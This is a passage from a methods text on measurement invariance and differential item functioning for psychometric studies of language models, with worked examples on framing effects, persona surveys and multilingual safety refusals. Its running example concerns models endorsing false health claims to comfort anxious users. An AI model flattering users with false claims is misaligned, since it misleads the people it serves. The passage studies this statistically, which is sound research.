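| Level | Equality it adds across groups | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items reflect the disposition | None |
| Metric | Loadings | How the disposition relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the disposition |
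| Strict | Error variances | No more than scalar for continuous scores, but needed for some comparisons of yes-or-no and ordinal ones |

The permitted comparisons follow from the equation. Suppose a researcher asks whether the disposition rises with the user's insistence, $x$. The covariance of item $j$ with $x$ is $\lambda_{jg}\,\text{Cov}(\eta, x)$, so the same relationship looks stronger in a group with a larger loading. An item's average score is $\tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\kappa_g$, where $\kappa_g$ is the group's average $\eta$. Two groups with equal average dispositions can therefore have different average scores because their intercepts or loadings differ.

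Leitgöb and colleagues use job satisfaction to illustrate what can cause each failure when the same people answer twice. A new parent may start to count time for family as part of job satisfaction, which breaks configural invariance. Someone whose values become less materialistic may give pay less weight, which changes a loading. After an unexpectedly large raise, someone may judge pay by a new standard, which changes an intercept. A framed prompt could have similar effects on a language model. For example, if a user says they are anxious, whether the model endorses a claim about a mole might depend less on its general tendency to accept false claims and more on its tendency to comfort people.

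### Fitting the factor models

Suppose 200 personas answer the six items in each of six groups, one for each pairing of P, Q or R with the neutral or anxious prompt. Each group provides six averages, six variances and 15 covariances, so the six groups together provide 162 numbers to explain. The *degrees of freedom* are 162 minus the number of parameters the researcher estimates.

| Factor model | Change from the previous row | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
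|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Every group has its own values; $\eta$ has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in each | 108 | 54 |
| Metric | One set of loadings; the variance of $\eta$ can differ between groups | 83 | 79 |
| Scalar | One set of intercepts; the average of $\eta$ can differ between groups | 58 | 104 |
| Strict | One set of error variances | 28 | 134 |

The scale of $\eta$ is arbitrary, so even in the later rows $\eta$ keeps an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in one group for reference.

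Adding equalities can only make the fit worse, so the researcher has to decide how much worse is acceptable. A chi-square test of the difference is very sensitive to sample size and, with enough respondents, will reject equalities that are wrong by a trivial amount. Most researchers therefore look at the comparative fit index (CFI):

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures misfit, $df$ is the degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which the items are uncorrelated. By the usual rule, a level of invariance holds if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 from the previous level. Some researchers also require that the RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom, rise by no more than 0.015.

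The rule is convenient but crude. If $\chi^2_0 - df_0$ is 3,000, the scalar step in the table can add up to 55 to the chi-square and still pass, although a chi-square test would reject equal intercepts at p < 0.001. All of that misfit could come from one item in one language model. The rule also doesn't show how much the misfit would distort the estimated latent shift.

This procedure treats the groups as separate samples. If the same 200 personas appear in all six groups, their scores are correlated, and the researcher needs the version for repeated measurements, which includes those correlations.

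### Yes-or-no and ordinal answers

The equations so far treat scores as continuous, but yes-or-no answers and ratings from 1 to 5 are discrete. For such items, psychometricians assume a continuous underlying response, $\lambda\eta + \varepsilon$, and *thresholds* that divide it into the observed answers. A yes-or-no item has one threshold and a five-point item has four. Scalar invariance then means equal loadings and thresholds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* calls this the usual standard for comparing averages when the respondents are language models, because their answers are typically ordinal.

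Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that equal loadings and thresholds are enough to compare latent averages when items have three or more ordered answers, but not when they have only two. The reason is that noise alone can change how often a respondent says yes. With a threshold of $t$ and an error variance of $\theta$, the probability of a yes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda\eta - t}{\sqrt{\theta}}\right)$$

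where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\lambda\eta = 0$, $t = 0.84$ and $\theta = 1$, the probability is 20%. If a framing only makes the answers more erratic, doubling the standard deviation of the error, it becomes 34% with no change in the disposition. With five answer options, the researcher could see the extra noise in the spread of the answers. A single yes rate does not show whether it rose because of noise or a latent shift.

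In one illustration, Tse and colleagues simulated answers from 1,000 people with a true latent difference between men and women, and gave three of the seven items unequal error variances. A scalar factor model detected the difference with five-point items but missed it with yes-or-no items (p = 0.49). They could detect it again after letting the error variances of those three items differ and keeping the other four equal. They recommend testing strict invariance for both kinds of item when comparing average observed scores instead of latent averages.

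Averaging 100 yes-or-no answers into a rate, as in the constructed example, does not solve this problem, because the noise changes the rate itself. Including some claims that P usually endorses under the neutral prompt would help. A latent shift towards endorsement raises the endorsement rate for every item, whereas extra noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so an item that starts at 80% would fall to 66%.

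### When some items fail

Full invariance is rare in survey data. One of several ways to continue without it is *partial invariance*, in which researchers let the failing items have different parameters in different groups and keep the rest equal. They usually find the item whose equality constraint worsens the fit most, free it, and refit the model. By convention, at least two items must keep equal loadings and intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues report that a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, but more detailed simulations found that it worked under various conditions.

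Under the wording explanation in the constructed example, the anxious prompt raised endorsement by 65 points for antibiotics and the mole, lowered it by 10 for knuckles, and left the other three items unchanged. Freeing the intercepts of the three items that changed leaves the unchanged items as anchors, so the estimated latent shift is zero, which is correct. This result depends on choosing the right anchors.

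The *alignment method* automates this choice. It starts from the configural factor model and chooses the averages and variances of $\eta$ that make as many loadings and intercepts as possible nearly equal, without changing the fit. In the example, a latent shift of zero leaves three changed intercepts and any other value leaves more, so alignment would also give zero.

The simplest solution, which alignment favors, can be wrong. For example, if a phrase raised endorsement of every claim by 10 points and every loading were 0.20, alignment would estimate a latent shift of half a unit and no changed intercepts. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that alignment works when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ between groups, although it sometimes works when half of them do.

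*Bayesian approximate invariance* replaces exact equality with an expectation that differences are small. A researcher might specify that differences between groups have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01, so 95% of them should lie within about 0.2 of zero. The method works best with many groups and many small differences that cancel out. When a difference is large or systematic, the method pulls the deviant parameter towards the average and distorts the invariant ones. A jump of 0.65 in the antibiotics intercept is that kind of difference, so the method is a poor choice where wording is likely to have strong effects.

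### Shifts need less than levels

The standard sequence makes all six groups equal at each step, which is more than a framing claim requires. Let $c$ be 0 for the neutral prompt and 1 for the framed one. The average score on item $j$ in language model $m$ is $\tau_{jmc} + \lambda_{jmc}\kappa_{mc}$, so the contrast is

$$(\tau_{jm1} - \tau_{jm0}) + (\lambda_{jm1}\kappa_{m1} - \lambda_{jm0}\kappa_{m0})$$

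This is the change in the intercept plus the change in the product of the loading and the latent mean. Writing the latent shift as $\Delta_m = \kappa_{m1} - \kappa_{m0}$ splits the product term into two parts:

$$\lambda_{jm1}\Delta_m + (\lambda_{jm1} - \lambda_{jm0})\,\kappa_{m0}$$

Only $\lambda_{jm1}\Delta_m$ depends on the latent shift, so the other part can produce a contrast without one. For example, if Q's latent mean is 2 under both prompts, and the framing raises an item's loading from 0.20 to 0.25, the score rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, or 10 points.

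If neither the intercept nor the loading changes between prompts, the contrast is $\lambda_{jm}\Delta_m$. The intercept cancels, so P and Q can have different intercepts without affecting the comparison of their shifts. The next table lists what each claim requires in a linear factor model.

| Claim | Equal loadings and intercepts across prompts, within each model | Equal loadings across models | Equal intercepts across models |
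|---|---|---|---|
| The framing shifts the disposition in P | Yes | No | No |
| The framing shifts it more in P than in Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| P has more of the disposition than Q under the neutral prompt | No | Yes | Yes |

A researcher can test the claim in the middle row by giving each language model its own intercepts, keeping them equal across its two prompts, and setting its neutral latent mean to zero. The factor model then estimates a shift for each of P, Q and R, but no differences in level between them. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a similar approach for repeated surveys in several countries. If measurement is invariant over time within each country but not between countries, researchers can estimate each country's change, and configural invariance still allows a general statement about its direction.

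Intercepts can differ between language models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, ranked 20 models by how often they chose the secular or emancipative option over a traditional one. They presented the options in a fixed order, with the secular or emancipative option second in 129 of the 141 items whose direction they could identify automatically. A model with a habit of picking the second option would therefore score higher on almost every item. Didenko and colleagues found no substantial order effect in a pilot, but the surviving records do not give the size of the pilot or of the effects. They acknowledge that such a habit would add a constant to a model's scores. The constant would distort the ranking, but the ranking could still be stable across topics and languages, as theirs was. The constant would cancel in a contrast between two prompts, provided that the framing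 did not change the habit.

Unequal loadings do not cancel, so they can distort comparisons of prompt effects across models. Suppose a framing shifts the disposition by 0.5 in both P and Q. The outcome is a rating from 1 to 5, with a loading of 0.8 in P and 0.4 in Q, perhaps because Q rarely gives extreme ratings. The score then rises by 0.4 in P and 0.2 in Q, so P looks twice as susceptible as Q. If both scores had instead risen by 0.4, the effects would look equal even though Q's disposition had shifted twice as far as P's.

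A test of metric invariance would detect this problem only if the ratio of Q's loadings to P's varied between items. If every loading in Q were half the corresponding loading in P, a factor model with equal loadings and a smaller spread of $\eta$ in Q would fit just as well, and the researcher would conclude that Q had shifted by only 0.25.

### Baselines and percentage points

The intercepts cancel only if the score is a linear function of the disposition. For rates of yes-or-no answers, researchers more often assume that the disposition acts on the *log-odds*, or *logit*, which is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$. A shift of one logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in percentage points depends heavily on the baseline.

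| Baseline rate | Rate after a shift of one logit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | +7.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | +20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | +3.1 |

If model P endorses a claim half the time and model Q endorses it 5% of the time, the same shift in the latent trait can look three times as large in P, even when the item has the same loading in both models.

Wang and Zhang's voting study shows how much the scale can matter. The share of risky votes rose from 5.4% by 76 percentage points with "thinking" off, and from 0.3% by 25 points with it on. The models look much less responsive to the prompt with thinking on when the change is measured in percentage points, but not in logits, where the increases are 4.3 with it off and 4.7 with it on. The 4.7 figure is very imprecise, because 0.3% corresponds to about one vote in 360, and the logit scale is itself an assumption.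 Still, these data give little reason to think that the latent shift was smaller with thinking on. They show more clearly that models with thinking on chose the risky option less often under both prompts.

### What tests on language-model data have found

Most of the evidence so far concerns tests written for people. Sühr and colleagues argue that treating a language model's score on a human personality or intelligence test as a measurement of the human trait is an "ontological error" unless someone has validated the test for language models. One study they review found that models' answers to personality inventories do not vary in the same patterns as people's. Another rejected tests of sexism, racism and morality because models' scores did not match their behaviour on related tasks. These findings are evidence against using the tests on language models, but most of them do not come from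 formal tests of invariance between models.

Sühr and colleagues also explain why human-like average scores are weak evidence. On a five-point personality test, human averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, close to the midpoint. A respondent that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the midpoint if half of the items are reverse-keyed.

In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, but only 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't be used to measure GPT-4's personality.

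The comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses standardised loadings, which depend on how much the respondents differ. All the runs used one model with the same instructions, and the model gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items. If the variance in open-mindedness between runs were about an eighth of that between people, the standardised loading would fall from 0.60 to 0.25 with no change in how the item works. This is why metric invariance concerns unstandardised loadings. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is debatable, and they report that earlier work using personas also failed to find invariance between people and language models.

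Sühr and colleagues' argument about benchmarks is more relevant to comparisons between language models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on law could raise its overall score without making it more generally intelligent. In a factor model, this would appear as higher intercepts on the law questions for that model alone. They conclude that researchers can't assume invariance between language models.

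Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) ran the full sequence of invariance tests in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*. In four preregistered studies, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to answer questionnaires as about 300 people from the UK, specifying each person's age, gender and usually ethnicity. They tested invariance between the simulated men and women, which is close to testing it across prompt conditions because the two groups differ mainly in a word of the prompt.

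In the second study, on how people rate their own computing skills, the CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level, 0.932 at the scalar level and 0.931 at the strict level. The drop of 0.021 at the scalar step is more than twice the 0.010 allowed by Cipriani and colleagues' own cutoff, so their hypothesis of invariance across gender was not supported. They call the evidence for scalar invariance "limited" but still count the hypothesis as supported. The small drop at the strict step does not change the scalar result. The loadings appear to be equal, but changing a persona's gender apparently moved some items by more or less than a shift in self-rated skill would explain. Differences between the average scores of simulated men and women may therefore come partly from the intercepts of those items.

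The scalar step failed by a wider margin in the first study, on awareness of climate change, where the CFI fell to 0.640. In the other two studies, the CFI fell by 0.003 or less. The questionnaire can therefore affect whether a change in the prompt preserves invariance, even with the same language model and the same kind of persona.

Cipriani and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with those of real people.

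| Questionnaire | Configural CFI | Metric CFI | Scalar CFI | Highest level that meets the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.894 | 0.853 | 0.762 | None |
| Self-rated computing skills | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.906 | Configural |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.961 | Metric |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.949 | Scalar |

Cipriani and colleagues also count the shame and guilt questionnaire as scalar invariant, although its drop of 0.011 is just over the limit. No questionnaire reached strict invariance. The two that did best were new, with items the researchers selected using simulated answers, while the other two came from research on people.

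### How strict the requirement should be

Some researchers doubt that failing these tests matters much. Their dispute, which began in cross-cultural psychology, is about whether comparisons need invariance at all, not about the strict level in particular. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue that much of the non-invariance between countries comes from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales. When two countries have very different averages, answers in one pile up near the end of the scale, where they have less room to vary together. A failed test is then poor evidence that people in the two countries understand the items differently. Welzel and colleagues also find that non-invariance makes little difference to how a measure relates to other variables, which they consider a better test of whether the measure works.

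The table of logits shows that the same shift in logits changes the probability by different amounts at different baselines. If P's baseline is 50% and Q's is 5%, a linear factor model would find a loading of roughly 0.23 in P and 0.075 in Q, and metric invariance would fail even though the item works identically in both on the logit scale. Language models often have very different baselines, so this is likely to happen in framing studies.

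Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that the critique contains conceptual and statistical errors. They answer its arithmetic argument by pointing out that existing factor models for ordinal answers allow for the ends of the scale. They also object that checking a measure against other variables assumes the comparability the check is supposed to establish. They give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

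In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues argue that non-invariance is an arithmetic artifact and offer a mathematical proof. Another commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accepts that multi-group factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but uses simulations and survey data to show that a measure can have the expected correlations and still be biased, for example by response styles.

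For framing studies, the reply by Meuleman and colleagues is more convincing. Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not by itself show that two models treat an item differently, and researchers should first respond to one by refitting on the logit scale or with thresholds. But the ends of a scale can only compress an effect, so they cannot make endorsement rise for antibiotics and fall for knuckles, as it does under the wording explanation. Correlations with other variables also help little in comparing the sizes of two shifts, because P's and Q's scores could predict sycophancy in other tests equally well even if every loading were twice as large in P as in Q.

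### Few groups and small groups

Some methods from cross-cultural research depend on comparing dozens of countries. Approximate invariance works best when many small differences cancel out, and multilevel factor models, which treat the groups as a sample, need at least 30 to 50 groups. Three language models under two prompts make only six groups, so the practical choice is to test for exact or partial invariance and examine each item closely.

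When language models are the respondents, the groups are often small, and passing an invariance test may only reflect a lack of data. Suppose two groups each have 25 independent respondents, and scores on an item have a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of 20 × √(2/25), or 5.7 points, so a test would miss a wording effect of 10 points more than half the time. With 200 respondents per group, the standard error is 2 points, and the test would almost always detect the effect. Small panels can also produce false positives. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, standard methods for clustered data produce them 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

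A researcher with small groups can still calculate how much non-invariance would overturn a conclusion. An unnoticed change in the average intercept biases the estimated shift by roughly that change divided by the average loading. Suppose the average loading is 0.20 and the estimated shifts are 1.0 in P and 0.6 in Q. An average intercept rise of 8 points in P alone would explain the difference between them. With 25 respondents per group, a test of any one item would usually miss a rise of that size. The intercepts would have to rise by an average of 20 points to explain P's entire shift, and a rise that large is much easier to rule out.

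## Differential item functioning: finding the items that react differently

When an invariance test fails, researchers need to find out which items have changed how they relate to the disposition. Such a change in an item is called *differential item functioning* (DIF). In the constructed example, the antibiotics item has DIF if P endorses the claim more often under the anxious prompt than P's general tendency to endorse false claims would predict.

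### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The usual definition for yes-or-no answers starts from the two-parameter logistic model:

$$\text{logit } P(y_{ij} = 1) = a_j \eta_i + d_j$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the disposition of respondent $i$. The *discrimination* $a_j$ is the item's loading on the logit scale, and $d_j$ is its intercept. If $c$ is 0 for the neutral prompt and 1 for the framed one, DIF adds two terms:

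$$\text{logit } P(y_{ij} = 1) = a_j \eta_i + d_j + (\delta_j + \gamma_j \eta_i)\,c$$

DIF is *uniform* if only $\delta_j$ differs from zero, because the framing then changes the log-odds by the same amount at every level of the disposition. It is *non-uniform* if $\gamma_j$ differs from zero. The table shows both kinds for an item with a discrimination of 1 and an endorsement rate of 20% at $\eta = 0$.

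| Disposition | Neutral prompt | Uniform DIF ($\delta = 0.6$) | Non-uniform DIF ($\gamma = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| 0 | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 2 | 65% | 77% | 83% |

Psychometricians distinguish DIF from *impact*, a difference between groups in the disposition itself. In a framing study, impact is the latent shift. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, likewise distinguish a treatment's effect on the construct, which carries over to other items that measure it, from DIF, which is specific to particular items. A researcher who says that anxious users make a model more willing to endorse false claims is predicting its responses to claims outside the study, so the statement requires evidence of impact.

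### Methods and their assumptions

The *Mantel–Haenszel* method compares respondents with similar *rest scores* (totals on all the other items). The next table has invented counts for the antibiotics item, with P's personas as respondents.

| Rest score | Anxious prompt: yes / no | Neutral prompt: yes / no | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 / 80 | 10 / 90 | 2.25 |
| High | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 | 2.33 |

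To combine the rows, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the yes and no counts under the anxious prompt in row $k$, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the counts under the neutral prompt, and $N_k$ the total. The common odds ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{9 + 17.5}{4 + 7.5} = 2.3$$

At similar rest scores, the odds of a yes are 2.3 times as high under the anxious prompt.

*Logistic regression* puts the rest score $R$ and the condition into one equation:

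$$\text{logit } P(y = 1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 c + \beta_3 R c$$

Uniform DIF appears in $\beta_2$ and non-uniform DIF in $\beta_3$.

Both methods go wrong if the rest score contains items with DIF. Under the wording explanation in the constructed example, the Great Wall item does not react to the framing. But the average total on the other five items rises from 1.0 to 2.2, because P now endorses the claims about antibiotics and the mole. Matching on the rest score therefore pairs personas under the anxious prompt with neutral personas who have more of the disposition, and endorsement of the Great Wall item appears to fall.

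*Multiple-group item response theory* estimates the disposition $\eta$ instead of using a rest score. The researcher keeps the parameters of the anchor items equal in both conditions, then tests whether each remaining item fits better with separate parameters. A *MIMIC* model (multiple indicators, multiple causes) pools the conditions into a single group and uses condition as a predictor of both the disposition and the item. The condition's effect on the disposition is the latent shift, and any direct effect on the item is DIF.

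With *regularised estimation*, the researcher does not have to choose anchors in advance. The method minimises misfit plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\delta_j|$, which shrinks small DIF estimates to exactly zero. Items whose estimates are zero then serve as anchors.

| Method | What has to be true | Non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | The rest score is a fair match for the disposition | Often misses it |
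| Logistic regression | The same | Can test for it |
| Multiple-group item response theory | The anchors are invariant and the response model is right | Can test for it |
| MIMIC | The same, and usually equal discriminations | Needs an extension |
| Regularised estimation | DIF is rare enough for the penalty to find the right anchors | Needs a second penalty |

Groups are small when the respondents are language models, which favours using MIMIC to detect DIF. *Differential Item Functioning in the SF-36 Physical Functioning and Mental Health Sub-Scales* cites simulations by Woods in which MIMIC was more accurate than multiple-group item response theory when groups were small. However, *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires* notes that MIMIC's accuracy for non-uniform DIF appears questionable.

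### Humans and chatbots on the same tests

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski et al., 2026) used the first two methods to compare people with chatbots. The human data came from 931 students who took a 22-item chemistry test and more than 4,800 people who took the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots answered each test 20 times.

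Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 exam items, while logistic regression flagged ten on each test. To measure false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. In these runs, logistic regression flagged nothing on the exam, but it flagged three chemistry items eight or more times. Those three barely correlated with the rest of the test (0.11 or less). Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend logistic regression for items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20, and consider Mantel–Haenszel too noisy to use alone.

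Their counts do not support that verdict on Mantel–Haenszel. It gave false alarms in 3.4% of the placebo tests on the exam and 2.5% of those on the chemistry test, both below the 5% that its significance level allows. Logistic regression gave slightly more false alarms on the chemistry test. A contaminated rest score might explain the long lists of flagged items, but this placebo test could not have detected contamination, because two random groups of people have no DIF to contaminate the score.

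The two methods also give opposite directions of DIF for all 20 items that both flagged. On chemistry item 16, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct. Logistic regression shows this item favoring the chatbots, while Mantel–Haenszel shows it favoring the students. Random noise would not reverse every item, so the most likely cause is a mistake in labelling the direction of the odds ratio. Comparing a few flagged items with the raw percentages is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

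### Prompt conditions as groups

Medical researchers face much the same question as framing researchers when they ask whether a drug relieves depression or only some of its symptoms. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, analysed 24 trials with 5,313 patients whom clinicians had rated on 17 symptoms. For yes-or-no items, their model is

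$$\text{logit } P(y_{ij} = 1) = \eta_i + b_j + (\Delta + \zeta_j)\,c$$

where $c$ is now 1 for the drug and 0 for a placebo, $b_j$ is how common the symptom is, and $\Delta$ is the effect on the average item. The deviation $\zeta_j$ is uniform DIF caused by the treatment, and the model treats it as random, like the slopes for wordings. (The trials used an extension for ordered ratings.)

The average effect was −0.20 logits, a reduction in symptoms, and the standard deviation of the item effects was almost as large, at 0.18. Allowing for this variation nearly doubled the standard error of the average, from 0.027 to 0.052. For a new symptom that could have been on the scale, the 95% prediction interval ran from −0.58 to 0.17, so the drugs might make some such symptoms worse. A plausible reason is that SSRIs can cause insomnia and loss of appetite, which are also items on the scale, so a side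 effect can raise the score without making anyone more depressed. Similarly, a word such as "reassurance" could raise a sycophancy score without making a model more sycophantic.

In the constructed example, the same model separates the disposition and wording explanations by how much the shift varies across items. The average shift is nearly the same, at 0.97 logits if the disposition changes and 0.91 if the wording changes the intercepts, but the standard deviation across items is 0.30 in the first case and 1.74 in the second.

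The 0.30 is not DIF, though, because this model gives every item the same discrimination, which makes the larger movement of items with high loadings look like an excess. To test whether an item moves more than the latent shift predicts, the researcher has to compare its movement with $a_j\Delta$, where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination estimated from differences among respondents under a single prompt.

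### Items that react differently in different models

The second use of DIF in a framing study is to find items whose excess movement depends on the language model. With personas as respondents, a simple regression for P, Q and R is

$$\text{logit } P(y_{ijm} = 1) = \eta_{im} + d_{jm} + (\Delta_m + \delta_j + \omega_{jm})\,c$$

for persona $i$, item $j$ and model $m$. Each model has its own latent shift, $\Delta_m$. The term $\delta_j$ is the extra movement of item $j$ that the models have in common, and $\omega_{jm}$ is the extra movement peculiar to one model. If "reassurance" makes every model endorse the antibiotics claim, the effect belongs to $\delta_j$. If only Q reacts to it, the average reaction still goes into $\delta_j$, but $\omega_{jm}$ is large for Q.

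The next table applies this idea to P and Q, assuming that both endorse every claim 20% of the time under the neutral prompt. P's disposition shifts, and Q reacts to the words. "Excess" is a claim's movement in logits minus the model's median movement.

| False claim | P's movement | Q's movement | P's excess | Q's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.54 | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| Great Wall | 0.77 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
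| Brains | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 0.98 | 3.12 | 0 | 3.12 |
| Mole | 1.19 | 3.12 | 0.20 | 3.12 |
| Knuckles | 1.39 | −0.81 | 0.41 | −0.81 |

Model P's excesses are small and follow the loadings, which this regression leaves out. Model Q's are large and concentrated in the health claims. Judging by the average movements alone, 0.97 and 0.91, the two models would have seemed to respond alike.

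The regression needs restrictions before it can be fitted. Three models and six items give only 18 contrasts, but the equation has 27 unknowns (three shifts, six common terms and 18 model-specific terms). Using the same item as the anchor in every model, and requiring the $\omega$ terms for each other item to average zero across models, leaves 18 unknowns.

Statistical software may set the anchor without the researcher noticing. In R, the formula `y ~ model * item * condition + (1 | model:persona)` specifies a version of this regression, and the default reference is the first item in alphabetical order. If that item is "antibiotics", its excess is zero by definition. Q then appears to have a latent shift of 3.12, and the three unaffected claims appear to have DIF of −3.12.

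### The identification problem

More data cannot correct a badly chosen anchor. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrate this with five items of equal discrimination. The first three are invariant, and items 4 and 5 have uniform DIF of 0.6 and 0.8. The table compares the correct account, in which the latent shift is zero, with one that wrongly uses item 5 as the anchor.

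| Item | Movement in logits | DIF, correct account (shift 0) | DIF with item 5 as anchor (shift 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

For every item, the shift plus the DIF equals the observed movement in both accounts. They therefore predict exactly the same answers, and no measure of fit can favour either one. In general, a researcher can add any number $k$ to the latent shift and subtract $a_j k$ from each item's DIF:

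$$a_j(\eta_i + kc) + d_j + (\delta_j - a_j k)\,c = a_j\eta_i + d_j + \delta_j c$$

The data support only comparisons between items. Item 5 moved 0.8 logits more than item 1 in either account, but we can't tell which of the two has DIF.

Suppose a phrase in a framing study raises the log-odds of endorsement by 0.8 on all five items. The result looks the same as a latent shift of 0.8 with no DIF, so none of the methods above would flag it. Failing to find DIF is therefore evidence against wording effects that vary between items, but not against a wording effect that is the same on every item.

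Unequal discriminations give some protection, because an artifact then goes undetected only if its effect on each item is proportional to that item's discrimination. Items keyed in the opposite direction give more protection. For example, the researcher can add true claims to detect a habit of agreeing. These have negative discriminations, so no latent shift could raise agreement with both true and false claims.

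Methods that don't require known anchors instead assume something about the pattern of DIF. In *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) choose the solution with the least total absolute DIF. When discriminations are equal, this sets the latent shift to the median item movement, which is zero in Wallin and Huang's example. This solution is right if more than half of the items are free of DIF. It can also be right when most items have DIF, provided the effects go in both directions. For example, with seven items, one invariant item is enough if three of the others move up and three move down.

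*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (2024) gives less weight to items that move unusually, but it has a similar limit. Its estimate of impact is consistent when fewer than half of the items have DIF, and a framing can easily cause DIF in half or more. If the six items had been the two geography claims and four health claims where agreement is comforting, Q's median movement would have been 3.12, and the geography items would have appeared to have DIF.

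Another common approach, *purification*, starts with a provisional set of anchors, removes any that show DIF and repeats the analysis until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang point out that the final set may still contain items with DIF. Chen and colleagues note that neither purification nor regularised estimation guarantees valid p-values, but that their own method does when its assumption about DIF holds.

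In a framing study, it is better to choose anchors before seeing the results, based on what the framing is about. The claims about Sydney and the Great Wall are reasonable anchors because nobody needs reassurance about them. If the anxious prompt still raises endorsement of both, that is better evidence of a latent shift than any automatically selected anchors could provide. Researchers would still need the true claims to rule out a general tendency to say yes.

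### Refusals in ten languages

The study of multilingual safety by Zhang and colleagues shows how anchor selection works with language models. The respondents were the 61 configurations, and the groups were ten languages. Each configuration answered 315 items in every language ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses. In their model, the log-odds that configuration $j$ responds safely to item $i$ in language $L$ are

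$$\alpha_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i + \delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL})$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the item's discrimination. Here $\theta_j$ is the configuration's safety in English and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much that changes in language $L$. The item's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$, the language adds $\gamma_L$ to every item, and $\tau_{iL}$ is DIF.

Standard purification did not work for Zhang and colleagues. After they removed items that nearly every configuration answered the same way, no item was invariant enough in all ten languages to be an anchor. When they kept those items, the estimated language effects and the average DIF had a correlation of 0.94 in absolute value, so the analysis could hardly separate the two. They instead assumed that DIF was close to zero in the 40 items with the least evidence of it across languages, and used a *horseshoe prior*, which shrinks most DIF estimates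 towards zero but leaves large ones mostly unchanged. With these changes, the correlation fell to 0.08.

To check the anchors, they simulated data in which they knew which items had DIF. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Items with DIF | DIF equally in both directions | DIF all in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
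| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

When half of the items moved the same way, the method did worse than picking anchors at random. In a third simulation, based on DIF estimates from the real data, 27% of the anchors were bad when half of the items had DIF. But those estimates came from the same anchors, so Zhang and colleagues treat this result as a consistency check. The right-hand column is more relevant to framing research because a phrase that asks for comfort will probably push most of the items it affects towards agreement.

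The broad results did not depend much on the measurement choices. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of xAI's Grok, and this number stayed between 19 and 22 when other languages served as the reference. Individual DIF flags were less stable. The lists of the 100 largest DIF effects under two different reference languages shared about 55 entries on average, which is far more than chance would produce but low enough to make any single entry uncertain.

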